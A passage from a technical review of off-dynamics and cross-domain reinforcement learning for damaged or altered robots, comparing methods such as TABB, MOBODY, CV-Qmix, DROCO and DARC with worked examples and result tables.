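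Chen and colleagues also added random noise to the robots' actions and compared DADiff with PAR, which measures mismatch by a single prediction error. On a hopper with restricted joints, DADiff lost less than 3% of its return at any noise level, while PAR lost 8% to 11%. On a walker with a restricted foot, DADiff lost 6% and PAR 45% at the strongest noise level, but at a weaker level DADiff lost 17% and PAR 4%. With five seeds, the walker results are too erratic to show which method copes better with noise.

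### Comparing learning targets

Two transitions can look alike and still lead to very different returns. For instance, raising a leg may help a light robot jump but topple one with a heavy torso. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Long, 2026) therefore compares transitions by their Bellman targets, the values towards which the Q-function is trained. Each target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

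Their method, TABB, trains a network to predict the reward r̂ and next state ŝ' that the target robot would obtain. The network learns from both datasets at first, then from target transitions only. For each source transition, TABB computes

mismatch = |(r + γV(s')) − (r̂ + γV(ŝ'))|

V is a value function trained only on target data. The transition's weight is exp(−mismatch), rescaled so that the weights in a batch add up to one.

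Suppose a source push earns a reward of 4 and leads to a state worth 100. If the network predicts the same reward and a state worth 99, the mismatch is 0.99 and the weight before rescaling is 0.37. If it predicts a state worth 95, the weight is 0.007. A 5% disagreement almost completely removes the transition, so the method depends on the scale of the rewards, as DARC does. Another drawback is that rescaling gives a batch with no suitable transitions the same total weight as a batch full of them.

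In Liu and Long's update rule, the Bellman target for a source transition still uses its recorded next state, although they describe the method as avoiding updates from the source dynamics. The protection against those dynamics comes from the weight, from V, and from training the policy on target data alone. When they let source data train the policy as well, the score on a cheetah with restricted joints fell from 42 to 9.

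With 5,000 target transitions and five seeds, TABB averaged 48.7 on twelve walking-robot tasks, compared with 37.6 for MOBODY. On eight hand tasks, it averaged 57, compared with 42. Among the damage tasks, the best result was on pen twirling with moderately restricted finger joints, where TABB scored 84 and the next best method scored 50.

For walking robots, the lead came mostly from tasks with altered bodies or friction. On the four tasks with restricted joints, a filter did about as well as the methods that predict the target's behaviour. OTDF, a 2025 filter that keeps the source transitions closest to the target data, averaged 52.7, compared with 53.1 for TABB and 51.1 for MOBODY.

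Liu and Long tested TABB's mismatch estimates directly by taking 10,000 source transitions and repeating each action from the same state in the target simulator. On both tasks they examined, transitions with a larger estimated mismatch also had a larger true mismatch. OTDF's distance ranked the transitions much less reliably.

### What 5,000 target transitions can teach

All of these methods need to learn something about the target from very little data. *MOBODY* reports prediction errors for the walker and ant at half the normal gravity or friction. Compared with a single model fitted to both datasets, its error was 36% lower on one task, about 5% lower on two and 3% higher on the fourth. One would expect such modest gains if the target encoder has to learn the target's movement by itself. The shifts were mild, so the errors may be larger after serious damage.

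The researchers also changed one part of the method at a time. The table gives average scores over eight gravity and friction tasks with the walker.

| Version of *MOBODY* | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 50.8 |
| Model learned from target data only | 34.0 |
| No requirement that T(z) returns s | 33.5 |
| Ordinary imitation, without Q-weighting | 32.8 |

A model trained on 5,000 target transitions alone was clearly worse, so the source data helped. But the last change did just as much harm without altering the model. In a separate comparison, adding predicted transitions improved results greatly, while the Q-weighting helped little without them. Apparently the predictions are useful only if something also keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour.

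The average score over four cheetah tasks fell from 52 with 5,000 target transitions to 44 with 500, which the researchers consider a small drop. But an ordinary algorithm that Yang and colleagues trained on source data alone averaged 51 on the same tasks. These mild shifts hardly require a model of the target, and with 500 transitions the model-based policy did worse than the one trained without target data.

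For the cheetah and walker, Yang and colleagues also trained on the target recordings alone, which is a harder baseline to beat. Each figure below is an average over eight gravity and friction tasks.

| Method | Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm, target data only | 40.5 | 51.4 |
| Same algorithm, plus diffusion data without energy guidance | 19.3 | 17.7 |
| Same algorithm, plus CEDGE's data | 46.7 | 56.7 |
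| *MOBODY* | 52.8 | 50.8 |

CEDGE's data added five or six points on each robot. MOBODY gained twelve points on the cheetah and none on the walker. Unguided diffusion data more than halved the score, so poor synthetic data can be much worse than none. Liu and Long do not report a comparison with target data alone, even though TABB's policy trains only on target data. On the cheetah with friction at five times normal, TABB scored 63.5, while the ordinary algorithm that Yang and colleagues trained on target data alone scored 64.1.

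The target recordings in these tests also came from a policy already trained to a medium standard on the altered robot, so they show a working gait. A model trained on a newly damaged robot's stumbles would have to predict a successful gait that is absent from its training data.

### Using the simulator only to reduce noise

Hemo and colleagues propose using the source more cautiously. They accept that the simulator is wrong and use it only to make estimates from target data less noisy. They do this with a control variate, a quantity with a known average that tends to rise and fall with the quantity being estimated.

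Suppose the aim is to find a gait's average score over all starting postures, but the real robot has tried only two. It scored 14 and 12, an average of 13. From the same two postures, the simulated robot scores 11 and 9, an average of 10. Over millions of postures, its average is 7. The two postures were therefore 3 points easier than usual, and the corrected estimate is

13 − (10 − 7) = 10

The simulator's scores for the gait are 3 points too low everywhere, but that error cancels because it affects both the 10 and the 7. Averaging real and simulated scores would instead have pulled the estimate towards 7.

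Simulators seldom err by a constant amount, so the general formula includes a coefficient λ. If X is the real score and Y the simulated score from the same posture, the corrected score is X − λ(Y − E[Y]). The bracket averages zero, so the correction introduces no bias whatever the value of λ. The variance becomes

Var(X) + λ²Var(Y) − 2λCov(X, Y)

If X and Y both have variance 16 and their correlation is 0.9, their covariance is 14.4. With λ = 1, the variance falls from 16 to 3.2, so one corrected real run is as precise as the average of five uncorrected ones. If the correlation is only 0.3, λ = 1 raises the variance to 22.4, and even the best choice, λ = 0.3, lowers it only to 14.6. λ should therefore be smaller when the simulator is worse.

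CV-Qmix starts with the Q-function's squared error on real transitions. It subtracts λ times the same error computed at the real states with the simulator's next state, then adds back λ times the average of that simulator-based error over many simulated transitions. It estimates the coefficient λ during training.

This requires a simulator that can start from any recorded real state and repeat the recorded action. In MuJoCo that is easy, since joint positions and velocities define the state, but it is impossible if the robot cannot observe its full state. CV-Qmix also has to correct for the fact that the simulated robot visits different situations. It weights each simulated state and action by

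w(s,a) = P_real(s,a) / P_sim(s,a)

and estimates this ratio with a classifier. The ratio leaves out the next state, so it need not become infinite when two exact simulators disagree slightly. It can still be very large for situations that the simulated robot rarely visits, and CV-Qmix ignores the simulator wherever the ratio reaches 3. A damaged robot that keeps stumbling would often be in such situations.

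Hemo and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the ratio is exact. In practice they estimate the ratio and set the total error to zero whenever it becomes negative, so the method as used is not strictly unbiased. The simulator can reduce only the variance that comes from which situations the real data contain, not the variance that comes from randomness in what happens next.

The first experiment estimated Q-values for a fixed humanoid policy, and the simulator's gravity differed in strength and direction from the real environment's. CV-Qmix was more accurate than real data alone at every sample size. Simple mixing was the most accurate with the fewest real samples, but CV-Qmix overtook it at about 2,000. With very little real data, then, the benefit of lower variance outweighed the harm from some bias.

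The researchers next trained policies in simulation and fine-tuned them on an altered ant and walker, using five seeds. They compared CV-Qmix with simple mixing, PAR and VGDF, the filter that compares the values of next states. The methods performed about equally well when the differences in physics were small or medium. With the largest difference, CV-Qmix was clearly best on the ant. On the walker, CV-Qmix and VGDF did best, while mixing and PAR deteriorated.

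On the ant, the average λ was 0.37 for the small difference and 0.08 for the large one, so CV-Qmix's clearest win came when it barely used the simulator to train the Q-function. It avoided being misled by the simulator, but so would a learner that uses only real data. CV-Qmix beat such a learner in this test, though the listed settings gave CV-Qmix five updates for each real step on the ant and the real-data learner only one.

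Another experiment, with one policy update per real step, changed joint friction and damping. When the simulator was close to the real environment, both mixing and CV-Qmix did better than real data alone. When it was far off, mixing did worse than real data alone and CV-Qmix did about the same. None of these tests included a dead or restricted joint. The closest combined a 13% difference in the strength of the ant's ankle motors with changes in gravity, friction and balance.

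## Training in advance for damage and pushes

Correcting rewards, filtering data and modelling the target all require recordings of the changed robot. Even ODRL's small offline datasets hold over four minutes of a cheetah's movement, but a robot whose thigh motor fails mid-stride may fall within a second. The alternative is to simulate damage and pushes during training, so that the policy can cope with them as soon as they happen.

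### The price of caution

Suppose a robot will face either normal or double gravity, and has two possible gaits with these returns:

| Gait | Normal gravity | Double gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Long leaps | 5,000 | 500 |
| Short steps | 3,500 | 2,500 |

Domain randomisation draws physical parameters φ, such as masses, friction and motor strength, from a chosen range at the start of each training episode. The policy then maximises its average return J over that range:

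max_π E_φ[J(π, φ)]

If both gravities are equally likely, short steps average 3,000 and leaping averages 2,750. If normal gravity has a probability of 90%, leaping averages 4,550 and short steps average 3,400. The policy therefore depends on which conditions the designers include and how often they expect each one.

Worst-case training ignores the probabilities. It considers a set U of possible dynamics, usually everything within a set distance of the source, and maximises the return under the worst of them:

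max_π min_{p∈U} J(π, p)

Leaping scores 500 under this objective and short steps score 2,500, so training favors short steps no matter how rare double gravity is. The robot then earns 3,500 in normal gravity, 30% less than a policy that specializes in leaping.

Randomisation can also make a policy too cautious. In *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2018) moved simulated robots from one physics engine to another. A single policy trained on randomised physics did well on the walker, less well on the cheetah, and failed on the hopper. They suspect that one running gait suits the walker under a wide range of physics, while the best gaits for the other two robots depend more on the exact conditions.

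A robot could identify which gravity it faces by trying both gaits or by measuring how its body responds to commands. It could then leap in one case and step in the other, without losing performance in either.

### An opponent that applies forces

Random pushes seldom hit a robot when it is least able to recover. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues therefore trained a second policy, the adversary, to choose the forces. They treated errors in the simulator as extra forces on the robot, so an adversary's effective pushes can simulate many kinds of error. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) describes this setup as a zero-sum game in which the robot maximises the expected return and the adversary minimises it.

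A force at a joint can imitate either damage or a push. If the adversary always cancels the thigh motor's torque, the thigh behaves as if its motor were dead. But if the adversary is limited to half of the motor's maximum torque, it can weaken the motor's strongest torques without cancelling them, so the adversary's torque limit determines how much damage the robot can practise for.

Training two policies against each other is difficult. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can learn faster than the robot, which makes its disturbances too aggressive and training unstable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites earlier work that found instability even in linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the simplest problems in control theory.

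### Worst-case values from recorded data

Training on fixed datasets can also prepare a policy for further changes. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, considered a robot that keeps wearing out after its policy has adapted to the target. They used the filter IGDF to train a hopper policy on expert recordings from a source with restricted joints and from an intact target. When they restricted the target's joints too, the policy lost 41% of its performance at ODRL's medium level and 72% at the hard level. The losses were greater when they trained with only a tenth of the target data.

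Their method, DROCO, learns from target transitions in the usual way but treats source transitions with suspicion. As in VGDF, several models trained on target data each predict a next state ŝ'_i. DROCO then trains the Q-function towards

r + γ[V(s') − β(V(s') − min_i V(ŝ'_i))]

Suppose the recorded next state is worth 100 and the models predict states worth 99, 97 and 80. With β = 1, DROCO uses the lowest value, 80. With β = 0.1, it uses 98. The lowest prediction approximates the outcome under the worst dynamics within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the source. On medium-quality data, the best β was 0.1 for the hopper and 1 for the walker.

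For the cheetah, the researchers trained on expert data from a source with restricted joints, then altered the target robot during testing. The table gives approximate normalised scores, most calculated from the percentage losses they report.

| Condition during the test | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged target | 67 | 80 | 48 |
| Joints restricted, easy level | 54 | Under 40 | Under 24 |
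| Body altered, easy level | 39 | 30 | 10 |
| Next states shifted to the lowest-valued ones nearby, largest scale | 42 | 21 | 8 |

OTDF outperformed DROCO on the unchanged robot but did worse after every change. Part of DROCO's advantage with restricted joints may come from the source data, which already included such joints. DROCO lost more performance in the test with altered bodies, and the researchers attribute this to the lack of altered bodies in the source data.

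DROCO treats mismatched source data pessimistically, but this did not lower its average score when the target stayed unchanged. Across sixteen tasks with restricted joints in the source, its scores totaled 1,105, against 970 for OTDF, and it came first on nine. The pessimism seems to help with the original shift as well as with later ones.

### Random torques on a humanoid

Domain randomisation can vary only the quantities that the simulator includes. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, show that changing such a quantity has the same effect as adding torques at the joints. A single joint illustrates the argument. If it has inertia I and receives torque τ, its acceleration q̈ satisfies Iq̈ = τ. A heavier limb with inertia I + D satisfies

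Iq̈ = τ − Dq̈

The original limb would therefore move the same way if it received an extra torque of −Dq̈. Changes in mass, gravity, friction and contact can all be expressed as extra torques too. But a simulator without joint springs, for example, can never produce a spring's extra torque.

The researchers therefore generate the extra torques from the robot's state with a small neural network. They give the network new random weights at the start of each episode and never train it, so it is not an adversary. The extra torque is limited to 50 newton metres at each joint, and the force on the body to 80 newtons. Half of the simulated robots receive no disturbance, so training also covers an ordinary gait.

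They compared this method with domain randomisation and with a simpler method that adds random forces unrelated to the robot's state. In one test, a simulated humanoid had to walk at 0.8 m/s with a stiff spring at every joint. None of the policies had been trained with these springs. The policy trained with the network's torques averaged 0.36 m/s, the one trained with random forces averaged 0.06 m/s, and the one trained by domain randomisation made no progress.

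A larger test used 2,048 simulated humanoids, which had to walk for 20 seconds despite pushes and sensor noise. It tested each method on the physical parameter ranges used for domain randomisation, then on ranges 10% wider with additional changes in friction.

| Training method | Success in the original ranges | Success in the wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| Random forces | 82.3% | 77.9% |
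| State-dependent torques | 99.7% | 98.4% |

The new method outperformed its competitor even in the ranges on which the competitor had trained. It also transferred to TOCABI, a real humanoid robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. On an ordinary laboratory floor, the three methods did about equally well. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, every policy trained with state-dependent torques got across, while every policy trained by domain randomisation fell. Some policies trained with random forces got across, but others fell or veered badly.

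The springs are the closest of these tests to joint damage. None of the tests involves a dead motor, which would require a disturbance that cancels the command at every step. A network with random weights is unlikely to produce such a disturbance, and it could not cancel commands above its limit of 50 newton metres.

### A stock of gaits to try

A robot can also learn many gaits while intact and find out after the damage which of them still works. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, applied this idea to a six-legged robot. Before any damage, a search in simulation builds a map of behaviours. For each kind of behaviour b, it keeps the controller that performs best:

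max_π J(π), among policies whose behaviour is b

One way to describe a gait is by the share of time each foot spends on the ground. The map then contains fast gaits that rely on every leg and others that hardly use a particular leg.

After damage, the robot works through these steps, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) also outlines:

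1. It picks a promising gait, starting from the performance that the simulator predicted.
2. It tries the gait and measures the result.
3. A statistical model, a Gaussian process, updates the expected performance of that gait and of similar ones.
4. The robot picks again, until it finds a gait that works well enough.

Suppose the map predicts 0.30 m/s for a gait that relies heavily on the left front leg, but the robot reaches only 0.05 m/s. The model then lowers its predictions for other gaits that rely heavily on this leg, so one failed trial rules out all of them. The robot does not need to diagnose the fault. Cully and colleagues also tested a robotic arm, which recovered in under two minutes, usually in under 30 seconds and with fewer than ten trials. When they searched the controller's many parameters directly, without the map, they found no working controller.

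A neural-network version appears in Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation*. Their method, DiR, trains policies one after another and rewards each for differing from its predecessors. For every earlier policy i, a network T_i learns to guess which action took the robot from one state to the next. Policy k receives the reward

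r + [α/(k−1)] × Σ_i [−log T_i(a|f(s), f(s'))]

The bonus is large when the earlier policies' networks would not have predicted the action. The function f removes the leg positions from the state, leaving the movement of the rest of the body. The robot can therefore earn the bonus by using different leg movements to move its body in a familiar way, which is more useful than learning to roll on the ground.

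The researchers trained ten policies for each robot and then damaged it. They ran each policy for 20 episodes and kept the best. The table compares DiR with ten ordinary policies that differed only in their random starting weights.

| Damage | Ten ordinary policies | Ten DiR policies |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, broken ankle | 1,119 | 1,365 |
| Ant, broken hip | 2,222 | 2,534 |
| Walker, broken leg joint | 2,868 | 3,060 |
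| Walker, broken foot joint | 1,006 | 1,342 |

A single ordinary policy did much worse than any of the groups of ten, so much of the benefit comes from having several policies to try. The difference in points understates the importance of the result for the walker's damaged foot. The usual walker reward includes one point for each step without a fall, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns about 1,000. Only DiR found a policy that made real progress with that damage, though its results varied widely between runs. The hopper has only one leg and so has few other ways to move, and every method scored about 1,000 when its foot was broken.

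Trying ten policies for 20 episodes each can take 200,000 steps, twice ODRL's online target budget. These trials would also strain a damaged machine. Cully and colleagues' map needs far fewer trials because each result updates the predictions for similar gaits.

A single policy can learn a range of fallback behaviours if it trains on several related tasks. In *Robust and Versatile Bipedal Jumping Control through Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) taught Cassie, a two-legged robot, to jump to many different places. The policy first learned one jump on the spot, then jumps to varied targets, and finally practised under randomised physics. Learning the full variety from scratch tended to produce very cautious behaviour or no jumping at all. The real robot jumped 1.4 metres forwards and onto a platform 44 cm high. When a push or a hard landing upset its balance, it could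 recover with a hop it had learned for another target. Policies trained on only a single jump did not easily become as robust.

### Working out what has changed

Trying whole gaits is slower than recognising the damage from the robot's own movement, which the joint-health policy of Zhang, Wang and Zuo does using the last ten steps. A policy with memory chooses each action from the history so far, π(a_t|s_0, a_0, …, s_t), and is trained to maximise its average return over many simulated bodies. Its behaviour can differ from one body to another, unlike a single cautious gait.

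*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* applies this approach to Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot. In each training episode, a randomly chosen joint loses power at a random moment. Early in training, the failed motor keeps a quarter of its torque, and the simulator reduces this towards zero as the policy improves. The critic, which is used only during training, receives the identity of the failed joint and compresses its inputs into 32 numbers. The actor learns to reproduce those numbers from the last three sets of sensor readings, so it has to infer the fault.

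The policy improved most when its memory grew from one set of readings to two, and more history added little. At 50 decisions per second, consecutive sets are 0.02 seconds apart, so a policy trained on power losses can detect one almost at once.

In simulation, knee faults were generally the hardest to handle, and the robot often responded by walking on its other three legs. After a hip fault, it could still use the affected leg for balance. In a hardware test, Kyon kept walking when its left rear knee suddenly lost power. The test was on flat ground because the robot had no system for sensing terrain, and the researchers report no success rate. It does show that a heavy robot can keep walking after such a fault without further learning.

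Longer memory becomes useful when a robot faces a change that was not part of training. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots, with two or four legs and with or without wheels. The policy can remember up to about 18 seconds of movement, including earlier attempts that ended in a fall. Training adds up the rewards over several attempts, so an early fall can be worthwhile if it reveals how the body works.

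The researchers then altered real robots in ways that training had not included:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| One knee of a four-legged robot locked | Tipped forwards, then walked on three legs after 2–3 seconds |
| Lower legs cut off | Stepped on the spot, then walked with large thigh swings after 7–8 seconds |
| Stilts attached to the legs | Took a few unsteady steps, then walked steadily |
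| Four-legged robot made to walk on two legs without ankle motors | Fell at first, then walked steadily on the third attempt |

These demonstrations lack success rates, but they are stronger evidence about unexpected damage than a test on faults seen in training. A simulation of ten unfamiliar commercial robots measured the value of memory. LocoFormer covered 96% of the distance to its goal on average, and 98% after five seconds of practice. A policy with a short memory covered 78%, even though it received a description of each robot's body. Training LocoFormer took 500 times as much computing as training a policy for one robot.

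Meta-learning prepares a network to learn quickly instead of relying on memory alone. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to a model that predicts the robot's next state and helps it plan. During operation, the model's weights θ change to fit the last few steps:

θ' = θ − η∇L(recent steps; θ)

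Here L is the prediction error and η is the size of the adjustment. Training chooses θ so that the adjusted weights θ' predict the steps that come next. After a leg fails, a few steps should then be enough to correct the model. In simulation, the researchers crippled a randomly chosen leg of the ant in each training run, then tested the method by crippling a leg that had always worked during training.

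They also trained a small real legged robot on carpet, styrofoam and turf. It followed its path better with the meta-learned model than with an ordinary one, even when the ordinary model was also updated as the robot moved. The improvement therefore depended on the starting weights and not only on the updating.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Motor Control in Changing Robot Dynamics and Environments* (2021) tested a simulated four-legged robot in normal conditions, with a fixed hip motor, on slippery ground and under outside forces. With meta-learning, the robot travelled 5.1 metres on average, compared with 2.6 metres using a policy trained only in normal conditions. The meta-learned policy was trained in all four conditions, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of training for known problems.

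### Guessing the range

The main objection to training in advance is that someone has to decide what to prepare for. *FT-WBC* (2026) observes that studies of damaged legged robots now cover more joints and kinds of failure, but still draw them from a list fixed beforehand. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026), for example, evaluates a four-legged robot with no failure, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, and two failed hind legs. Success on listed faults is weak evidence that a policy can handle a fault nobody simulated.

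If the range of training conditions is very wide, the policy may become too cautious or fail to learn. Worst-case training is especially sensitive to this range, because an adversary strong enough to pin a robot to the ground makes every gait equally bad, so the robot learns nothing. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) criticises earlier methods for assuming that someone has already tuned the set of possible conditions, and proposes a method that still works when the set includes unrealistically hard conditions.

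Target data can help with this choice. Yu and colleagues train a single network that receives the physical parameters μ as an extra input, so each value of μ gives a different gait. In the target, they keep the network's weights fixed and search for the value with the highest return:

μ* = argmax_μ J_target(π_μ)

The values the search finds need not describe the target's real physics. A gait learned for a slippery floor might be the best one for a robot with a soft foot, even if the floor is not slippery. The search therefore has only a few numbers to adjust, and in the main hopper and walker tests it used up to 30,000 steps on the target. It enabled a hopper trained with a rigid foot to move on a soft one, while the other methods failed even with further training on the same amount of target data. The search still depended on variety in training. When the researchers randomised only two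 of the hopper's parameters, no method transferred it successfully to the other physics engine, but their search succeeded when they randomised five.

Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, use target recordings to decide when the range of simulated conditions is wide enough. They train several critics to give accurate values in familiar simulated conditions and to disagree just outside them. If the critics also disagree about the target recordings, the target is probably unfamiliar, so the method widens the range, trains again and repeats the check. In a simulated ant with altered mass, disagreement fell and the return in the target rose as the range widened.

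They tested the method on ANYmal-D, a real four-legged robot, starting from ten recorded runs of a safe existing policy. With simulated changes in body mass of up to 1 kg either way, the critics' estimates differed too much and the check blocked deployment. The policy passed with changes of up to 3 kg, a narrower range than the simulator's default of 5 kg. After a similar adjustment for friction, the robot carried a 3 kg load over three surfaces for 60 seconds at a time without a failure. These trials show that the narrower range was enough, but not that the default would have done worse.

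The method widens the range of one parameter at a time and needs recordings that represent the target well, which may not be available from a newly damaged robot. If the simulator varies only mass and friction, widening those ranges will not teach the robot to walk after a motor fails.

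## Can the source robot do what the target task requires?

A policy trained only in the source can learn only what the source robot can do. Yang and colleagues built CEDGE because reward correction and filtering cannot produce target behaviour beyond what the source covers. How serious this limit is depends largely on whether the source or the target robot is damaged.

### Two assumptions about the source

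Eysenbach and colleagues make two assumptions for DARC. The support assumption is that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source:

p_target(s'|s,a) > 0 ⟹ p_source(s'|s,a) > 0

Anything that can happen to the target robot must also be possible for the source robot in the same situation. For example, if a hard push can topple the target robot from some posture, it must have at least a small chance of toppling the source robot from the same posture. The source robot may also do things the target robot can't. Without this assumption, the best target policy might rely on movements that no policy could practise in the source. Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta, in *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support*, call the assumption full support and consider it often unrealistic, especially when the dynamics differ a lot.

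The return assumption concerns π*, the policy with the highest return in the target. Its return J must be similar in both domains:

|J_source(π*) − J_target(π*)| ≤ 2R_max √(ε/2)

Here R_max is the largest return of any trajectory, including the entropy bonus, and ε is the total dynamics mismatch DARC allows a policy over an episode. The best source policy may still fail in the target. If several policies tie for best in the target, only one has to meet the condition. The theory behind LoDADA, the 2026 filter from *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, still uses a version of this assumption.

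The support assumption covers every possible step, including those no good policy would take, while the return assumption covers only the runs of one policy, so either can hold without the other.

### Which robot has the dead motor

Suppose the target cheetah has a dead thigh motor and the source cheetah is intact. The best target policy can send that motor zero torque without lowering its return. The same policy also sends the source cheetah's thigh motor zero torque, so both cheetahs move identically and earn the same return, which satisfies the return assumption exactly.

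The support assumption holds only if the dynamics include some noise. MuJoCo is deterministic, so a full-torque command to the thigh always moves it in the source cheetah but never in the target. The same command therefore cannot produce the target's next state in the source, although the source cheetah can still reach that state with zero torque.

Now suppose the source cheetah has the dead motor and the target is intact. The best target gait probably uses the thigh motor, which cannot push in the source whatever the command. The best target policy would also do badly in the source, because the motor would not respond to the policy's commands. In practice, damage usually happens to the real machine, which is the easier direction. The harder direction can arise when engineers repair a robot after recording its movements, or when a simulator leaves out something the machine can do.

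Guo, Wang and colleagues tested the harder direction in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*. On their ant and walker, the source motor still works at 20% of steps, so the support assumption holds. But the probability of ten powered pushes in a row in the source is 0.2^10, about one in ten million, so a gait that needs them is possible there but practically never happens.

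The same problem occurs in other sciences that compare random processes. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods based on the ratio of the probabilities that two processes assign to a whole sequence. The variance of this ratio grows uncontrollably with sequence length when the processes barely overlap, and the ratio does not exist when one process reaches states that the other cannot.

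| Test | Is every target transition possible in the source? | Does the best target policy do well in the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Motor dead in the target | Yes, with some noise | Yes, equally well |
| Wall only in the target | No | Yes |
| Motor fails in the source with probability 0.8 | Yes | Probably not |
| Motor dead in the source | Not without noise | Probably not |
| Stronger gravity in the target | Not without noise | Probably not |

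### The wall that broke an assumption

DARC's obstacle task violates the support assumption because the source environment has no wall for the cheetah to bounce off. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge this and note that DARC still succeeded.

DARC's objective averages only over steps taken in the source, so it leaves out the bounce off the wall, which happens only in the target. It does include steps where the robot runs backwards through the place where the target has a wall. Those steps are easy in the source but impossible in the target, so the correction penalizes them. Running forwards avoids the wall and gets the same return in both domains, which satisfies the return assumption.

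Transitions missing from the source therefore do harm only when a good target policy needs them. Of the two assumptions, the return assumption matters more for DARC, although one task with three random seeds is limited evidence.

### DARC with the damage reversed

Guo and colleagues ran DARC on four robots, first with the source robot broken, then with the robots intact and gravity altered in the target. The table gives each DARC policy's return in the domain where it trained and in the target. The last column gives the figure they label as optimal in the target.

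| Test | Robot | DARC in the source | DARC in the target | "Optimal" in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken source | Cheetah | 6,995 | 4,133 | 8,543 |
| Broken source | Ant | 5,197 | 4,280 | 6,183 |
| Broken source | Walker | 3,896 | 2,669 | 3,899 |
| Broken source | Reacher | −11.2 | −26.3 | −7.2 |
| Gravity × 1.5 | Cheetah | 4,897 | 653 | 6,894 |
| Gravity × 1.5 | Ant | 2,170 | 1,587 | 5,320 |
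| Gravity × 1.5 | Walker | 4,130 | 257 | 4,254 |
| Gravity × 1.5 | Reacher | −17.2 | −55.3 | −8.3 |

Every policy did worse in the target than in the source. When the researchers put the damage back in the target, as in the 2020 tests, DARC's returns in the source and target were very similar. On the ant, the gap between source and target returns widened as the source motor's failure probability rose from 0.2 to 0.5 and then 0.8.

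Their explanation is that the return assumption fails. DARC picks the best policy among those that behave similarly in both domains, and the best target policy is no longer in that group.

Daoudi, Prieur and colleagues (2023) found in *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* that DARC suits broken targets but may fail under other shifts. In their experiments, it seemed to work mainly when the source matches the target accurately in some regions but not in others. A dead motor in the target meets this condition, because the two robots behave the same whenever the source robot's motor is idle too. Stronger gravity in the target does not, because a body in flight falls faster there whatever its motors do.

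### Why the two returns should have matched

The failed assumption explains why DARC did not reach 8,543 on the cheetah, because a source robot without a working thigh motor cannot practise the best gait of a healthy one. But it does not explain why the same policy earned 6,995 in the source and only 4,133 in the target, because the healthy target cheetah can copy everything the damaged one does by leaving its thigh motor off.

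An exact correction should have taught the policy to do this. In the one-joint model of DARC's penalty, the expected correction for a command is the same whichever robot has the dead motor. A policy that stops using the joint loses some source reward if the target is damaged, but none if the source is damaged, because the motor has no effect there. With a damaged source, the best command is therefore zero, apart from some randomness that the entropy bonus encourages and that shrinks with the simulator's noise σ. Both robots would then move identically and earn the same return.

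The cheetah's case does not depend on this simplified model. Replacing the trained policy's thigh command with zero changes nothing in the source, where the command has no effect on the motor. With this change, the target cheetah moves the same way as the source cheetah, so it should also score about 6,995.

On these figures, the cheetah fell 4,410 points short of the "optimal" score. About 1,550 of those points are the difference between the optimal score and what DARC achieved with the damaged body. An exact correction should have closed the other 2,860, nearly two-thirds of the shortfall. The shortfall therefore suggests an inaccurate Δr as well as missing support. This is an inference from the published figures, and Guo and colleagues do not draw it.

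They report that DARC learned "an arbitrary value for the broken joint", which then did harm in the target. They consider this an artefact of the setting and attribute it to the failed assumption. But we would expect an arbitrary command if the estimated Δr had little influence on that joint, because the source reward gives the policy no reason to prefer one command to another.

### A heavier penalty and more data

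Guo and colleagues tried weighting the correction by 1.5 and 2 instead of 1. In most cases the gap between source and target narrowed, but the return in the target fell. A larger weight should have helped if the correction were accurate but too weak. They suggest that a larger weight makes the policy prioritize behaving alike in both domains over earning reward.

An exact Δr would create no such trade-off on the broken cheetah. The policy loses no reward by sending zero torque to a dead motor, so it can avoid the penalty, and doubling the penalty would then have no effect. The fall in return suggests that the estimated Δr also penalised useful movements of the healthy joints.

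More target data did not help either. When the researchers increased DARC's target steps from 20,000 to 50,000, its return went from 4,133 to 4,037 on the cheetah, from 4,280 to 4,342 on the ant and from 2,669 to 2,538 on the walker. They conclude that DARC is inherently suboptimal in this setting. The result is evidence against a shortage of data as the cause, but classifier error could still be responsible, because more data barely reduces some classifier errors.

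*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) examines such errors. Estimating a probability ratio with a classifier typically works when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), but above that the estimates are often severely wrong. In a one-dimensional test, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially. In the one-joint model, a full push with σ = 0.1 produces a divergence of 50 nats.

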